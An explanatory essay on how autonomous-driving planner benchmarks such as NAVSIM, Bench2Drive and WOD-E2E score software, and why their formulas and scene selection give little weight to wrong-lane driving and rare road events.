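Researchers who build driving software usually report its score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of driving scenes with a formula for scoring the software. By late 2026, the best planners outscored human drivers on one such benchmark and completed more than nine in ten routes without a fault on another. These scores are weak evidence that a planner would stay out of an opposing lane, avoid a towed tree or obey a police officer's wave, because the formulas give such errors little weight and the scenes that provoke them are rare.

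### Distance from a recorded path

The oldest design is open-loop scoring. The software receives a recording of a human's drive up to some moment and plans the next few seconds. The tester then measures how far its planned positions are from where the human went. The usual figure is the average displacement error:

error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

Here d₁ to dₙ are the distances between the two paths at *n* moments.

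A benchmark that scores planners by their average distance from a human driver's position can rate a planner in the opposing lane above one that slows for a cyclist. Suppose the human drives straight at 10 m/s for four seconds. One planner drives at the same speed but 3.5 m to the left, in the opposing lane, so its average error is 3.5 m. Another stays in its lane but drives at 7 m/s because a cyclist is ahead. It falls 3 m further behind the human every second, so its average error, measured every half-second, is 6.75 m.

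A planner can also get high open-loop scores without detecting anything. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) describes how a small network called AD-MLP got competitive scores on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, without any camera images. It used only the car's speed, navigation command and past path. A later network did nearly as well without the past path. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced a newer benchmark, about 75% of nuScenes scenes are trivial straight driving, so continuing as before is usually right, but a car that did so would also drive straight through a row of cones.

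*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the open-loop errors of seven planners with their driving scores in a simulator. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. With only seven planners, that is indistinguishable from chance. One planner, UniAD, had the smallest error but the second-worst driving score.

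### NAVSIM's rules

NAVSIM replaced distance with rules. The software receives sensor data from one moment of a real drive and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulator moves the car along that plan while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements, whatever the car does. The scene's score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) ÷ 12

NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, and C for comfort. Each runs from 0 to 1. The rest of the score is multiplied by NC and DAC, so hitting a pedestrian or leaving the road gives a score of zero. The benchmark averages the scores of all scenes. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the benchmark as open-loop testing, because the software plans once and gets no feedback.

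The formula has no term for being in the correct lane. The second version of NAVSIM, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added one:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) ÷ 16

DDC is driving direction, TLC is obeying traffic lights, LK is lane keeping, and HC and EC are two measures of comfort. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), a planner gets full marks for driving direction if it drives less than 2 m in an oncoming lane within one second, half marks for 2 to 6 m, and zero for 6 m or more. nuPlan, the older benchmark from which NAVSIM takes its recordings, uses the same distances. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan paper, nuPlan also halves the score when a planner hits an object such as a cone.

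Under these thresholds, a car moving at less than 2 m/s (4.5 mph) can creep along an opposing lane, or stop there facing traffic, without losing any marks for direction, because it never covers 2 m in a second. The direction and lane-keeping terms also exclude intersections. Zoox found its 62 unnecessary lane crossings at or near intersections, so both terms might have missed many of them.

The second version also cancels a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. This makes sense when the human was passing a double-parked truck. But if the human's crossing scored zero for direction, software that stayed in the opposing lane for all four seconds would lose no points for direction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures.

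### Driving a whole route

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine. It has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 types of situation. For each route, the driving score is

score = share of the route completed × p₁ × p₂ × …

with one factor *p* for each infraction. Wang and colleagues give 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route after running a red light and hitting another car therefore scores 100 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 42. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, which *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) defines as the share of routes completed with no infraction except driving too slowly.

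Closed-loop tests can also have faults. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's separate comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still. The correlation between the two was 0.97 across eight models, so a robotaxi that stopped in an opposing lane and stayed there would score well on comfort.

### The leading scores

*FPD-Drive* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker NIO and two universities, appears to report the highest published NAVSIM scores. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest Bench2Drive scores. Its system puts a layer of driving skills, rules and controllers around an existing model called AutoMoT.

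| Benchmark | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | FPD-Drive-Pro | October 2026 | 95.5 (human drivers: 94.8) |
| NAVSIM v2, hard scenes | FPD-Drive-Pro | October 2026 | 58.1 |
| Bench2Drive | ROSE-Drive with AutoMoT | November 2026 | 97.7, with 93% of routes successful |

Progress has been fast. *DiffRefiner* (Yin, Ju and colleagues, 2026), first posted in November 2025, reported a record Bench2Drive score of 87.1 and a success rate of 71.4%. It also reported 87.4 on NAVSIM v2, far above the current 58.1, but on an easier set of scenes. Even scores on the same scenes may not be comparable. *How Many Futures Are Enough?* (2026) notes that some predate a correction to the filter that excuses human rule-breaking.

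### What one wrong-lane turn costs

Suppose a planner turns left out of a parking lot and continues along the opposing lane of an empty street. It hits nothing, stays on the paved road, drives smoothly and makes 90% of the possible progress. Under the first NAVSIM formula, it scores (5 × 0.9 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12 = 0.958, or 95.8 out of 100, which is above the human average.

Under the second formula, the score depends on how fast the planner drives on the wrong side. If the planner scores zero for lane keeping, the weighted average is (5 × 0.9 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) ÷ 16 = 0.84, which the software multiplies by the direction score.

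| Speed in the opposing lane | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s | 95.8 | 0 |
| 4 m/s | 95.8 | 42 |
| 1.5 m/s | 95.8 | 84 |

The table holds the other marks constant, though a slow car would usually lose some for progress as well.

A zero on one scene barely changes the average score. The standard test has about 12,000 scenes, according to the original *NAVSIM* paper. If the score on one scene falls from 95.8 to 0, the average falls by 95.8 ÷ 12,000 ≈ 0.008 points. Papers usually report one decimal place, and it would take about 13 such failures to lower the average by 0.1.

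Bench2Drive is more sensitive because it has only 220 routes, so one failure lowers the success rate by 0.45 percentage points. But a planner could fail all five routes of one type, such as a construction site, and still succeed on 215 of 220 (97.7%), about five points above the current leader. Such a weakness is plausible, since *Bench2Drive-Plan* found that most planners still have trouble with accident scenes, construction, junctions without signals and yielding to emergency vehicles.

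### A planner without a view of the street

Löwens and colleagues, from the German supplier Bosch and the University of Lübeck, tested how much a benchmark score depends on detecting the current traffic. They took DrivoR, a planner that scores 93.7 on NAVSIM v1, and replaced its camera images of the scene with stored image data from up to ten earlier drives within 20 m of the same spot. The altered planner scored 91.1 with information about the road layout and the car's own motion, but none about the vehicles, pedestrians or signals in front of it.

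It could do this largely because the test lasts only four seconds. If the human driver was already braking for a red light when the scene began, the car's speed and acceleration show that, and the stored data include the junction ahead. The planner also drove more slowly than the original, so it met fewer other road users in those four seconds.

A planner that cannot detect a cone, a queue or a police officer can therefore score within three points of one that has cameras. A high NAVSIM score isn't good evidence that a planner uses its cameras well, although it doesn't show that the planner ignores them either.

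The same change lowered scores far more on Bench2Drive, where cars start from a standstill and drive for longer. The driving score fell from 61.0 to 34.7, and the success rate from 30.5% to 9.5%. In RealEngine, a photorealistic simulator, the altered planner scored 28.1 on safety tests with added road users, compared with 53.8 for the original. Longer tests that force the car to respond to other road users seem much harder to pass by repeating habitual driving patterns.

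### Starting slightly off course

The hard scenes in NAVSIM v2 are variants of nuPlan recordings. After the first plan, the software must plan again from synthetic images that show the street from up to 2 m to either side of the human driver's path. Cao and colleagues checked whether poor image quality was causing the lower scores. An older planner, LTF, scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on synthetic images from the same positions, but 44.2 on synthetic images from shifted positions. The shift in position therefore lowered LTF's score much more than the use of synthetic images did.

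The direction scores from these variants are the most direct benchmark evidence about driving in oncoming lanes. FPD-Drive-Pro scored 99.9 for direction from the original positions and 95.1 from the shifted ones. Each scene is scored 0, ½ or 1, so FPD-Drive-Pro must have lost points for driving in an oncoming lane in roughly 5% to 10% of the shifted scenes. The designers had discarded starting positions that already broke a rule, so it did not start any of these scenes in the wrong lane.

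FPD-Drive-Pro has the best overall score of the ten planners compared in *FPD-Drive*, but only the eighth-best direction score from shifted positions. DriveZero-Scale, which is second overall, has the best direction score from those positions, at 97.7. The overall ranking would therefore mislead anyone looking for a planner that stays out of opposing lanes. These direction scores don't measure how often a planner errs in ordinary driving, because a car that follows its lane properly is seldom 2 m off course.

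### Tests built from rare scenes

Waymo has released WOD-E2E, a dataset of challenging and unusual scenes. *SimWAM* (2026) describes the dataset's scoring rule, which compares a planned path with three reference paths that people have rated from 0 to 10. A path close to one of them gets a score based on the ratings, and a path far from all three gets at least 4.

The minimum score of 4 is reasonable because three examples cannot cover every good way through a scene, but it also applies to bad paths that nobody rated. For example, a planner that turned into the opposing lane would score about 1 if the raters had given that turn a 1, but at least 4 if none of the three references resembled it. The test is also open-loop, so it can't show whether the car would get back to its own side.

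Fail2Drive tests planners on rare situations in closed loop, using 100 pairs of routes. Each pair consists of an ordinary route and a version of it with an unfamiliar appearance, layout or behaviour. Comparing a planner's results on the two shows how much the planner depends on familiar conditions.

Huang and colleagues report much lower scores on Longest6, a set of 36 longer routes. Without ROSE-Drive's additions, AutoMoT scored 89.7 on Bench2Drive but 25 on Longest6. The complete ROSE-Drive system scored 52 on Longest6. One reason is that penalties multiply along a route, so two errors with a factor of 0.70 leave at most 49 points, and a longer route gives more chances for errors. Another is probably that the team revised ROSE-Drive's skills and rules using records of its runs on Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive, but kept Longest6 out of that process. The score of 52 is therefore a better guide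 than 97.7 to how the system would perform on roads its developers had not studied.

*FPD-Drive* reports a similar contrast. The basic version scored 94.9 on NAVSIM v1, but it completed only 55% of the route on average in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator it had not trained on. At HUGSIM's most extreme level it scored 28.1, below the older DrivoR's 32.5. The paper also shows a NAVSIM scene in which every rival planner in the comparison left the road and hit a parked vehicle, despite high average scores.

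Vision-language models might help with odd scenes, and Waymo already uses one to interpret them. In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) asked ten such models and 20 licensed drivers 20 questions about each of 20 unusual dashcam clips. Half the drivers and half the clips came from Lima, and the rest came from New York. People from the two cities gave similar answers, but the models' answers differed from theirs. Another language model, acting as judge, rated the agreement between people and models at only 0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2. The figure fell to about zero when the researchers excluded models from the judge's family.

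This result is a reason for caution, but it is not a failure rate. The researchers chose clips because the models disagreed on them, and many of the questions had no correct answer. The models were also describing streets, which is a different task from driving.

### Why a test set misses rare events

Suppose a situation such as an officer waving traffic into the opposing lane occurs once in 10,000 miles. A 1,000-mile test set would contain 0.1 of these events on average, and the probability that it contains none is e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90. A planner that always got the situation wrong would most likely score the same as an otherwise identical planner that always got it right.

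In October 2025, NHTSA reported that Waymo was driving two million miles a week. A fleet driving that much would encounter the situation about 200 times a week. If its software mishandled 5% of those encounters, it would make ten errors a week because of a weakness that the test set had a 90% chance of missing.

Real benchmarks are not much larger than the one in this example. NAVSIM draws on about 120 hours of driving, or 2,400 miles at an average of 20 mph, so there is a 79% chance that it contains no such event. Measuring how well the software handles these events takes far more data than finding one example. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 encounters without a failure, or three million miles of ordinary driving. Waymo's fleet was covering that distance in about ten days. A university would have to search for rare scenes in other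 people's recordings or invent them.

NAVSIM's scene selection may remove some of the rare events in its data. The benchmark excludes scenes in which the recorded human driver scored below 80, because a low human score often indicates a labelling error. But if cones or a police officer had directed the driver outside the area marked as drivable on the map, the driver would have scored zero and the scene would also have been excluded.

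### Whether benchmark rank predicts behaviour on the road

Benchmarks are still useful for comparing research. Two groups can test their planners on the same scenes with the same formula, and NAVSIM gives a consistent planner the same score every time, which no road test can do. Designers have also fixed several serious faults. NAVSIM's designers removed easy scenes, which cut the score from 79 to 22 for a planner that simply holds its speed and direction. The second version added the penalty for driving in oncoming lanes.

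Robotaxi companies do not appear to base software releases on benchmark scores, and Waymo has its own tests for new releases. *FPD-Drive* and *ROSE-Drive* do not include any robotaxi's deployed software in their comparisons, so weaknesses in the planners they compare are not evidence of faults in a Waymo or a Zoox.

There is reasonable evidence that the newer scores predict performance in other simulations. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM v1 score and the Bench2Drive driving score. But much of this correlation comes from the gap between weak and strong planners, and it is only 0.6 among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores. SafeDrive scored highest of the eight on collision avoidance and came third on NAVSIM, but fell to fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalised it for driving too slowly. Progress predicted the Bench2Drive score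 much better than collision avoidance did (0.83 against 0.45).

Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners and found that a reduced version of the NAVSIM v2 score explained about 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop score. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reported weaker results in simulation, where standard open-loop measures correlated poorly with driving quality and the best new measure had a correlation of 0.69.

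All of these studies compare one artificial test with another. Cao and colleagues write that they neither demonstrate nor claim a direct correlation with the performance of real vehicles, and no public study appears to have compared planners' benchmark ranks with their errors per mile on city streets. A robotaxi company could do this without revealing any code, by running several of its past software releases on a public benchmark and publishing the scores beside each release's rate of wrong-side driving. The results would show whether a release that scored two points higher also spent less time in opposing lanes.
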